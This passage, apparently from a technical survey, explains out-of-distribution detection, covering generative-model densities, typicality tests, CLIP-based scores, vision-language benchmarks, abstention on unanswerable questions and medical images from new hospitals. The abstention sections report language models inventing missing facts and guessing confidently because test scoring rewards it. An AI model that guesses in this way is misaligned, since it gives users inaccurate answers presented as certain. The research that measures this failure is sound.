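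Some of that difference came from networks whose pre-training data included the supposedly unknown classes. Several of the best had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, and their AUROC was much higher than that of other networks with almost the same accuracy. Pre-training on images of deer is an advantage for an engineer who wants to detect deer. But the high score gives little indication of how the network would handle an object that was also missing from its pre-training data.

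## Generative models that rated unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones

Unlike a classifier, which learns only what separates its known classes, a generative model learns from the training images themselves, without labels, and can then produce new images of the same kind. Many generative models also assign every possible image x a density, p(x), which should be high for images like the training data and low for others. A simple detector could therefore flag x as unfamiliar when p(x) is low.

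In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed checking a neural network's inputs against an estimate of the density of its training data. Where the density is low, the classifier had few or no training examples, so engineers have little reason to trust its answer. The method needs no labels or outlier images, and for years researchers regarded it as the principled way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### House numbers scored above photographs

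Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is a reversible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that familiar images get a high density, which the model computes exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

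The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to new images in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

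The whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause this. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same result. So did models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet when tested on house numbers. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference.

Density performed far worse than guessing as a detector. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an AUROC of 9.5% for a version of PixelCNN on the same pair of datasets. Reversing the rule, so that high density marks an image as unfamiliar, would work here but fail in other cases. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, the model did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs, so a reversed detector would have missed them.

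### Why plain images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to contrast. For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally for every image, they derived an approximation:

mean log p(house numbers) − mean log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 measure how much more the pixel values vary in CIFAR-10 than in the house-number images, for each of the three colour channels. The a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Since every term is a square times a positive number, the difference cannot be negative, whatever the weights are. The house-number images have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so the researchers say they "sit inside of" it.

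The approximation is crude, since it treats the two averages as equal and does not cover the full version of Glow. But it implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its density, and the researchers tested this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey. The density of both datasets rose. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute these ratings to image complexity instead, with simpler images receiving higher densities. Ren and colleagues attribute them to background. In a model trained on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log density at 0.85. Handwritten digits (MNIST), which have a lot of black around them, received higher densities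 than the clothes.

These explanations overlap, since a picture with low contrast or a large plain background is usually also simple. In all three, the density combines contributions from thousands of pixel values, most of which belong to smooth patches and backgrounds. The few that show whether the picture contains a horse or a house number have little effect on the density.

### High density where no samples fall

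Another explanation is that high density was never the right thing to look for. Consider a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Its density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin itself. But the amount of space at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹. The probability of drawing a sample at that distance is proportional to the product of the two:

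r³⁰⁷¹ · exp(−r²/2)

This product peaks at r = √3071, or about 55.4. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 standard deviations from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density in the shell, but the region near the origin has so little volume that in practice no sample falls there.

Statisticians call the region where samples fall the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that house numbers, like the origin of the Gaussian, have high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. They had noticed that the model never generated anything resembling a house number. Their clothing model likewise never generated an all-black image, though it gave that image the highest density of any input they tried. Choi, Jang and Alemi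 also considered this explanation but concluded that typicality was not a crucial factor.

### Likelihood ratios

If background dominates the density, a detector could try to subtract it. Ren and colleagues train a second model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some of the values at random, usually 10–20% of them. This damages the objects but leaves the overall statistics of the background, so the second model should learn only those. The score is the difference between the two log densities:

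LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

A low value suggests that x is unfamiliar. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar house numbers rose from 9.5% to 93.1%, and for distinguishing clothing from unfamiliar digits it rose from about 9% to over 99%.

Ren and colleagues also tried a more practical problem, recognising DNA from unknown bacteria. They trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 discovered after 2016, using fragments 250 letters long. Plain density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, and its AUROC was 62.6%. The ratio raised this to 75.5%, better than any classifier-based method in the comparison, but it still misranked about one in four pairs of known and unknown fragments. Unknown bacteria genetically close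 to the known classes were harder to detect. Their background and distinctive patterns both resemble the training data, so subtracting the background helps less.

The method also needs a replacement rate. The researchers chose it using other unfamiliar data, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, and showed that simulated data can be used instead. Both options require guessing what kind of unfamiliar input to prepare for.

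### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues estimate an image's complexity with an ordinary compression program. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, they use the size of the compressed file, L(x), in bits per dimension. The score compares it with the model's own figure:

s(x) = [bits per dimension under the model] − L(x)

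Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a familiar photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while the general-purpose compression program needs 5 and 3. Subtracting the program's figures from the model's gives scores of −1.5 and −0.6. The house number now ranks as stranger because the model saves fewer bits on it than on the photograph.

Serrà and colleagues report that this score matches or outperforms existing detectors across many datasets, and it has no settings to tune. But it can only remove errors that complexity causes. If familiar and unfamiliar images compress equally well, the correction shifts both by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

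### Testing for typicality

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags images whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. It takes a batch of M images and compares their average with the average H over the training set:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

The researchers set ε by drawing many batches from familiar images held back from training and choosing a value that about 99% of these batches stay below. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The first three rows are for Glow and the last is for PixelCNN.

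| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Clothing | Letters in various typefaces | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test solves the original problem if ten images arrive together and all come from the same source. A car that encounters a single deer has no such batch, and successive video frames of the deer would not work as one because the test treats the images in a batch as independent.

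The last row shows a more basic failure. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of densities, so no density threshold could separate them, however large the batch. Glow had the same problem when trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

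Yucen Lily Li and colleagues object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that typicality also depends on which property of the data the test measures. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies 55.4 from the origin, so it is perfectly typical by distance. But its coordinates average 1, while the average for random samples has a standard deviation of only 0.018 around zero. By that measure, the point is 55 standard deviations from the mean, and the origin is perfectly typical.

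### Why density alone cannot settle the question

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would answer a different question from the one a detector has to answer. Let q(x) be the density of unfamiliar inputs and π their share of all inputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is unfamiliar:

P(unfamiliar | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

For a given π, this depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), not on p(x) alone. Recording the data on a different scale, such as the logarithm of brightness, leaves the ratio unchanged but changes p(x) and may change the order in which p(x) ranks the images.

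In their simplest example, familiar inputs follow a one-dimensional Gaussian p(x) with mean 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow a Gaussian q(x) with mean 2. Both have variance 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is exp(2x − 2), so larger values of x are more likely to be unfamiliar. A density detector flags values far from zero in either direction. It gives −3 a high anomaly score, even though that value is about 3,000 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar if the two kinds of input are equally common.

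The correct density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. If the engineer instead uses a bad model, N(μ,1), and moves its centre μ far to the left, the model describes the familiar data increasingly badly. But its ranking approaches the ideal one, which treats larger values as stranger, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%.

The example understates the usefulness of density a little, because the bad model wins only if the unfamiliar inputs are on the right. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the correct density would still score 85.5%. Density is therefore a reasonable hedge when it is unknown where the unfamiliar inputs will be. But the argument does show that improving a density model need not improve detection, and Li and colleagues also found this in practice.

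Researchers trained normalising flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, a better fit to faces made detection worse. The researchers also took the Gaussian distributions used to compute Mahalanobis distance, fitted to ImageNet-1K features, and deliberately made them less accurate by making them more spherical. Detection of classes outside ImageNet-1K improved steadily as the fit got worse.

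This happens partly because a density model captures details that do not matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model of breeds would assign a much lower probability to every dog than to any cat. A user who wants to detect other animals needs a model of only "dog" and "cat", and must choose that level of detail in advance.

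### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators now use, learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start with pure noise and remove it in steps. Their error in removing noise from a picture gives an approximate value for the picture's log density, so it can also serve as a score.

Generative models that produce better images still do not detect unfamiliar ones reliably. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet-1K, and found that it detected unfamiliar plants and animals fairly well but failed "catastrophically" on textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them, so a detector that flags only poorly restored images will miss them. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also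 strongly affects diffusion models, especially at low noise levels. Its complexity-corrected ratio gave results comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models.

DISC, a 2026 detector by Jaziri and colleagues, replaces the single density score with several measures, including one of structure and one of similarity as a person might perceive it. When butterflies were the familiar images, the structural measure separated out flipped and partly blacked-out pictures, while the perceptual measure responded more to CIFAR images. The researchers claim that DISC at least matches leading detectors on both images and tables of data, but they base this on particular benchmarks.

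Their proof about the limits of single scores extends a 2021 result by Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath about detection itself. For almost any single score, some other distribution of images produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar images, so the detector flags both equally often.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked whether any detection method can be guaranteed to work in general. In their setting, the method receives only samples of familiar data. The possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions are known, but not which pair applies. Detection is learnable if, given enough samples, the same method's error rate almost certainly comes as close as desired to the best achievable for every possible pair.

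The one-dimensional example shows how this can fail. Suppose the familiar data follow N(0,1), the unfamiliar data follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1), and half the test inputs are unfamiliar. A detector built for the right alternative errs on 15.9% of inputs. Because the training data are identical in both cases, any single detector must err on at least 21.7% of inputs in one of them, however much familiar data it is trained on.

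These distributions overlap, which makes the problem harder. Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for cases without overlap, if the method must choose from a set of rules with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension). They found some restricted cases where detection is learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. They also count detection as learnable when the number of samples needed depends on the particular distribution, so that nobody can fix it in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap is not enough, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Further assumptions make detection possible:

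| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the sample size be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly one of the densities can change | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| No overlap, and a familiar region that is convex (without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
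| The same, with familiar data that have a density | Yes | No |

If a gap of τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the method accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. It is much like the nearest-neighbour detector with a single neighbour. But the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may be of little use for images with 3,072 values.

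The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input without assumptions about those inputs. They do not show that detection must fail on a particular problem, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An engineer cannot confirm that gap from the training images alone, because its width depends on objects the system has not yet encountered.

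## Large pre-trained models given unusual images and unanswerable questions

Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o learn from a large part of the internet, which includes deer, hamsters, striped textures and most of the other things that the classifiers failed on in earlier tests. If enough data could make everything familiar, detectors of unfamiliar inputs would rarely be needed. It is hard to check whether it could, because a tester would first have to find something missing from the training data.

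### What unfamiliar means when the training data are secret

A researcher can find an unfamiliar image for a CIFAR-10 classifier by avoiding its ten classes. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, have no such list. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that the makers of most leading models release only the parameters or nothing at all, so outsiders cannot tell which classes were missing from the training data. Collecting very rare objects does not solve the problem, because some may have been in the training data anyway, and we would learn little about ordinary use from testing only on them.

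Researchers have therefore changed what they test. Some let the user name the classes that matter and treat everything else as unfamiliar, even if it was in the model's training data. Lin and colleagues look for common objects in forms or settings that probably seldom appeared in the training text. Others ask language models questions that have no definite answer or leave out a fact needed to answer them.

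### Comparing an image with names

CLIP, the model trained on captioned images in the OpenOOD comparison, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector v, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector t. According to *TagFog* (2024), CLIP's training data were 400 million image–text pairs from websites. Training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowered that of mismatched ones:

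c = v · t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

An engineer can build a classifier without labelled images by typing the name of each class. The software then picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. The names replace the class centres of the Mahalanobis method, which had to come from labelled examples. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) calls these names "concept prototypes".

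The software still has to pick a name for every image. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns of "blind predictions" on images that belong to none of the listed categories. Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a way to detect these images, called maximum concept matching. With the sign reversed so that a high score means unfamiliar, it is:

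s(x) = −max_k exp(c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j / τ)

Here c_k is the image's similarity to the name of class k, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the class names are car, cyclist and pedestrian. A photograph of a cyclist has similarities of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.12, and a photograph of a deer has 0.20, 0.22 and 0.21. The highest similarity is 0.22 for both, so it cannot separate them. But with τ = 0.01, the top share is 99.99% for the cyclist photograph and only 67% for the deer photograph.

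The formula is the same softmax score that did poorly on ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps with CLIP because it uses the gap between an image's highest similarity and its average. They found that this gap is larger for familiar images, although the highest similarities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

How well it does so depends on τ. At τ = 0.001 the deer's share would also be 99.99%, and at τ = 1 both photographs would get about 35%. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) notes that engineers need to tune the temperature on their own data, which makes a method without labels less convenient. It also reports that the plain highest similarity works well after fine-tuning, especially when the classes are closely related.

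Maximum concept matching, like the logit-based scores that Yucen Lily Li and colleagues tested, can flag a familiar image as unusual because it shows two known classes. A photo of a cyclist next to a car might have a similarity of 0.22 to each name, so the top share would be only 50%. The detector would then rank this ordinary street scene as stranger than the deer. *GL-MCM* (2023) also matches local parts of the image, which should matter most in pictures with several objects.

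### When the unknown has no name in the list

Later methods add names of things the image should not be, called negative labels. The score becomes the share that goes to all the known names together:

s(x) = −Σ_known exp(c_k / τ) / [Σ_known exp(c_k / τ) + Σ_negative exp(c_j / τ)]

If "horse" is a negative label and the deer's similarity to it is 0.25, the combined share of the three known names falls to 7%. The list only needs to contain something closer to a deer than the known classes are, so it can work without "deer" itself. Adding up the shares of the known names also solves the problem of the cyclist next to the car, because the score no longer depends on which of the two fits better.

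The method fails when an unknown object is closer to a known name than to any negative label. An image of someone riding an electric unicycle might have a similarity of 0.27 to the known name "cyclist" and 0.17 to the negative label "horse", and the known names would get almost 100% of the probability. A longer list of negative labels helps only if it includes words close to the known classes. But designers usually choose labels far from the known names to avoid flagging familiar images as unknown, so the list has the fewest labels for unknown objects that resemble known classes (near-OOD objects).

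Because CLIP was trained on data from the internet, it can tell a horse from a cyclist even if the engineer supplies no pictures of either. A classifier trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians might not be able to do this. The engineer still has to guess what kinds of things might turn up, much as with outlier exposure, but describes them in words instead of supplying photographs.

### Common objects that the models missed

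Lin and colleagues tested whether large models answer correctly about unusual input, without asking them to flag it. They define an unfamiliar case as a pair of an image and an object. The object may be in the picture but have little to do with its main subject, such as a book somewhere in a living room, or it may have an odd form, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. The model has still learned the object's correct name, so this is closer to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

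They took images and labels from two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and two of driving scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. Two smaller models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then scored how well each picture matched the name of each object. Lin and colleagues show that, with ideal training, such a score f would be:

f(x, c) = τ · log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + b(x)

The logarithm measures how much more likely the name c is given the picture x than in general. The last term, b(x), depends only on the picture, so it does not affect the order of the names. A scoring model flagged an object if its score was below 0.05 or if another name ranked higher. In a photograph with several objects, only one can rank first, so the ranking test tends to flag the rest.

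Objects flagged by only one of the two scoring models went into the simple set, and those flagged by both went into the hard set. The in-distribution set came from pairing images with categories at random and leaving out the flagged pairs. People checked samples of the result. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 of them simple and 18,000 hard.

Models answered two questions about each object, whether the picture contained it and whether the picture did not contain it. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the two kinds of question are equally common.

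| Model | Set | All questions | "Does it contain …?" | "Does it not contain …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | In-distribution | 92.0 | 95.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | Simple | 73.4 | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 65.1 | 71.0 | 59.3 |
| Gemini | In-distribution | 91.1 | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| Gemini | Simple | 71.8 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| Gemini | Hard | 63.5 | 65.9 | 61.2 |

Both models scored about 27 points lower on the hard set than on the in-distribution set. On the direct question, GPT-4o missed 4% of objects in the in-distribution set and 29% in the hard set. Its accuracy at counting objects also fell, from 48% to 36%.

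The direct question is the better measure because the negative one is confusing and Lin and colleagues scored replies by looking for "yes" or "no". In one of their examples, the picture contains a book and the question is whether it does not contain one. GPT-4o replied, "No, the image does not contain a book." The "no" matches the correct answer, but the rest of the sentence is wrong.

Telling the models to work through the picture in steps seems to have changed how they handled the word "not" much more than what they found in the pictures. This instruction raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but the whole gain came from the negative questions, where accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Gemini found no more objects when asked directly (65.1%, against 65.9% before). GPT-4o's accuracy on the in-distribution set fell from 92.0% to 78.1% with the instruction, and most of that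 drop also came from the negative questions.

### How unfamiliar the hard set is

Lin and colleagues tried to show that these cases are outside the training data. They collected 50 open models whose makers had listed their training data, applied the same flagging procedure to COCO images that the models had trained on, and searched all the text accompanying each image for the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text mentioned the object in no more than 5% of cases. Many of the models belong to the same families and share data, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent tests, but the result suggests that training text often doesn't mention secondary objects.

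The argument that the cases are unfamiliar is weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret. Lin and colleagues infer it from the two models' accuracy, which fell by about as much as that of open models. But the benchmark is supposed to measure that fall, and other things could cause it, such as objects that are small or half hidden.

The selection method would also concentrate any wrong labels from the original collections in the hard set, because it keeps objects that people had labelled as present but that CLIP and BLIP-2 could not match to the picture. This is a real concern for LVIS, where GPT-4o answered only 42% of the hard questions correctly and Gemini 35%, both worse than guessing. A model that consistently finds no such object gets both questions wrong, so scores below 50% would be expected whether the models overlooked the objects or the objects were not there.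 On COCO's hard set, GPT-4o scored 71%.

GPT-4o and the Gemini 1.5 family, which Lin and colleagues cite for their Gemini results, date from 2024. They are well behind the models in use in late 2026, so the figures don't give the current error rate. The benchmark contains some evidence that size alone would not close the gap. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL did better than the 7-billion-parameter version on the hard sets from COCO, nuScenes and Cityscapes, but worse on LVIS. However, this compares two small models from one family, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than size.

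### Questions that should get no answer

Language models can reply "I can't tell" when a question doesn't restrict them to yes or no. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they do so when they should. In one example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give. The model should ask for the dog's weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

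The researchers compiled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, or omit a fact or intention needed to answer them. In the terms of the reject option, a question with a missing weight calls for ambiguity rejection, while one about a recent event is closer to novelty. For mathematics and science, the researchers took questions from standard tests and deleted the background information, leaving only the final question.

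The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Any reply that expresses doubt, points out the problem or asks for missing information counts as abstaining. A smaller language model classified the replies and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The datasets also contain answerable questions, and the models seldom abstained on those.

Recall varied widely among the 20 models and the datasets. It was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Average recall was almost the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For the image classifiers, by contrast, error fell slowly as networks got larger.

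### The effect of reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. They often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

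Longer reasoning did not consistently improve abstention. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort.

Two pairs of models are a small basis for a claim about reasoning models in general, and all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers had also checked their judge only on replies from ordinary models, so it may have been less accurate on reasoning models. However, they found a similar pattern in a separate experiment on Tülu 3, an open model whose makers released a version after each stage of training. The early stages, in which the model learned from example replies and human preferences, mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which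 rewarded answers that software could check, made it worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that current models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty. Some of their own evidence suggests a narrower fault, because the models often expressed doubt in their chains of reasoning but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, detection works at least partly, and the weak point is the fallback, which here means abstaining. That would also explain why a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) describing when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model without causing many more needless refusals.

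### Why guessing pays

The way tests are scored may partly explain why models guess instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

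Suppose a test counts only correct answers, and a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and ranks higher, despite giving about 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular leaderboards and found only one test, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give none, including GPQA in science and SWE-bench in programming.

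Taking λ points off for each wrong answer changes the incentive. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it pays only if:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model that guesses in the example scores 40 and the model that abstains still scores 60. With λ = 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, the same threshold that Chow's rule gave for the cheque reader. A test designer can therefore set λ according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

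The argument proves that such tests reward guessing, but not that this is why models guess. The decline in Tülu's last stage of training fits that explanation well. Kirichenko and colleagues also suggest a simpler cause for the failures on questions with missing facts, that the training examples included few such questions. The two causes need different remedies, since a new scoring rule would do little if the model never trained on questions that called for abstaining.

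Abstaining at a chosen threshold also requires the model to estimate p. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models, with the right prompt, gave better calibrated estimates of whether their answers were correct. This is consistent with the finding that size hardly affects abstention, because a model can give a good estimate when prompted for one and still give a definite answer when not prompted for an estimate.

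*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes to train language models to reason about their uncertainty. One standard way to reward honest confidence is the Brier score, which penalises a stated confidence q by (1 − q)² if the answer is right and by q² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.70 for claiming certainty and 0.21, the lowest possible, for stating 30%. But the penalty can only correct confidence on the questions used in training, so a model calibrated on those could still be overconfident about other kinds of question.

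## Medical images from new hospitals, with few labels

In diagnostic imaging, unfamiliar inputs and scarce labels occur together. Specialists have few examples of rare diseases to label, and hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. A model that works well at the hospitals that supplied its training images may do badly at another, and that hospital may have too few labelled images to detect or correct the problem.

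### Tumour slides from a held-out hospital

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on real changes in data, includes the Camelyon17 task, in which a model predicts whether a patch of 96 × 96 pixels from a microscope slide of a lymph node contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a fourth hospital. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

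An ordinary classifier labelled 93.2% of held-back patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of those from the new hospital. This is covariate shift, because the images change but "tumour" and "normal" are still the right labels. The main cause is probably that laboratories stain their slides differently. Three training methods designed to make models more consistent across hospitals or other groups did no better there, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

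Accuracy at the new hospital also varied by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) found that simply distorting the training images at random, including their colours, raised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%. But the standard deviation there was still 7.4 points, against 1.2 at the training hospitals, so models that looked almost equally good at the training hospitals could differ greatly at the new one.

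The gap between hospitals may partly reflect the choice of slides. The held-back patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which makes them easier. The ten slides from the new hospital could also be unusually hard, though results from the best method for using unlabelled slides are some evidence against this.

### Pre-training on unlabelled images

Hospitals collect unlabelled slides in their normal work. Self-supervised pre-training uses such images to teach a network general features before it trains on the few labelled ones. In SimCLR, a widely used method, the software makes two distorted views of every image in a batch by cropping it or changing its colours. The network turns each view into a vector z, and training minimises this loss for each pair of views i and j of the same image:

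loss = −log [exp(sim(z_i, z_j) / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k) / τ)]

Here sim is cosine similarity, τ is a temperature, and the sum covers every view in the batch except i. Suppose the batch has two images, so view i has one partner and there are two views of the other image. If τ = 0.1 and view i has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.5 to each of the other two views, the partner's term makes up 91% of the sum and the loss is about 0.1. If all three similarities were 0.5, the loss would be about 1.1.

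The choice of distortions determines what the features leave out. When colours change at random between the two views, the network cannot match the views by stain colour and has to use other properties, such as the shapes of cells. This helps with tumour slides, but it could discard useful information where colour is a sign of disease, as in a rash.

In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), Azizi, Culp and colleagues tested a three-stage method called REMEDIS. A network first learns from labelled everyday photographs, then from unlabelled medical images with SimCLR, and finally from labelled medical images. The baseline skips the second stage. The table shows results in a new setting, first with no labels from that setting and then with all available labels. The figures are AUROC for the diagnosis, in per cent, except for skin conditions, where they are the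 percentage of cases with the right answer among the model's top three.

| Task | Baseline, no local labels | REMEDIS, no local labels | Baseline, all local labels | REMEDIS, all local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 75.5 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Fluid in the retina | 71.8 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 78.5 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 79.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 95.8 |
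| Colorectal cancer survival | 66.4 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| Breast cancer | 71.1 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 75.0 |

Without local labels, the extra pre-training in REMEDIS improved results by 8.5 points on the lymph-node task and 4.8 on the survival task, but by less than 1.5 on the other four. Local labels usually helped more than the extra pre-training. Adding them improved REMEDIS by about ten points on skin conditions and eight on lymph nodes.

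The strongest claim for REMEDIS is therefore that it needs fewer local labels. Azizi and colleagues report that it matched the baseline's best result with 1% to 33% of the local labels, although they give the range as 6% to 33% elsewhere in the paper. The reduction also depends on which baseline is used. REMEDIS needed 1,179 local images to reach the lower end of clinicians' performance on chest X-rays. The baseline needed 2,630, and a weaker baseline pre-trained on a smaller set of photographs needed 11,959.

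Needing fewer labels can save years as well as money. For the survival task, the label is whether the patient died of the cancer within five years, and Azizi and colleagues note that collecting 645 examples took more than five years. But the method needs many unlabelled images, about 50 million patches for the two tasks that used tissue slides. It may help less with rare diseases, because unlabelled images of them are scarce too.

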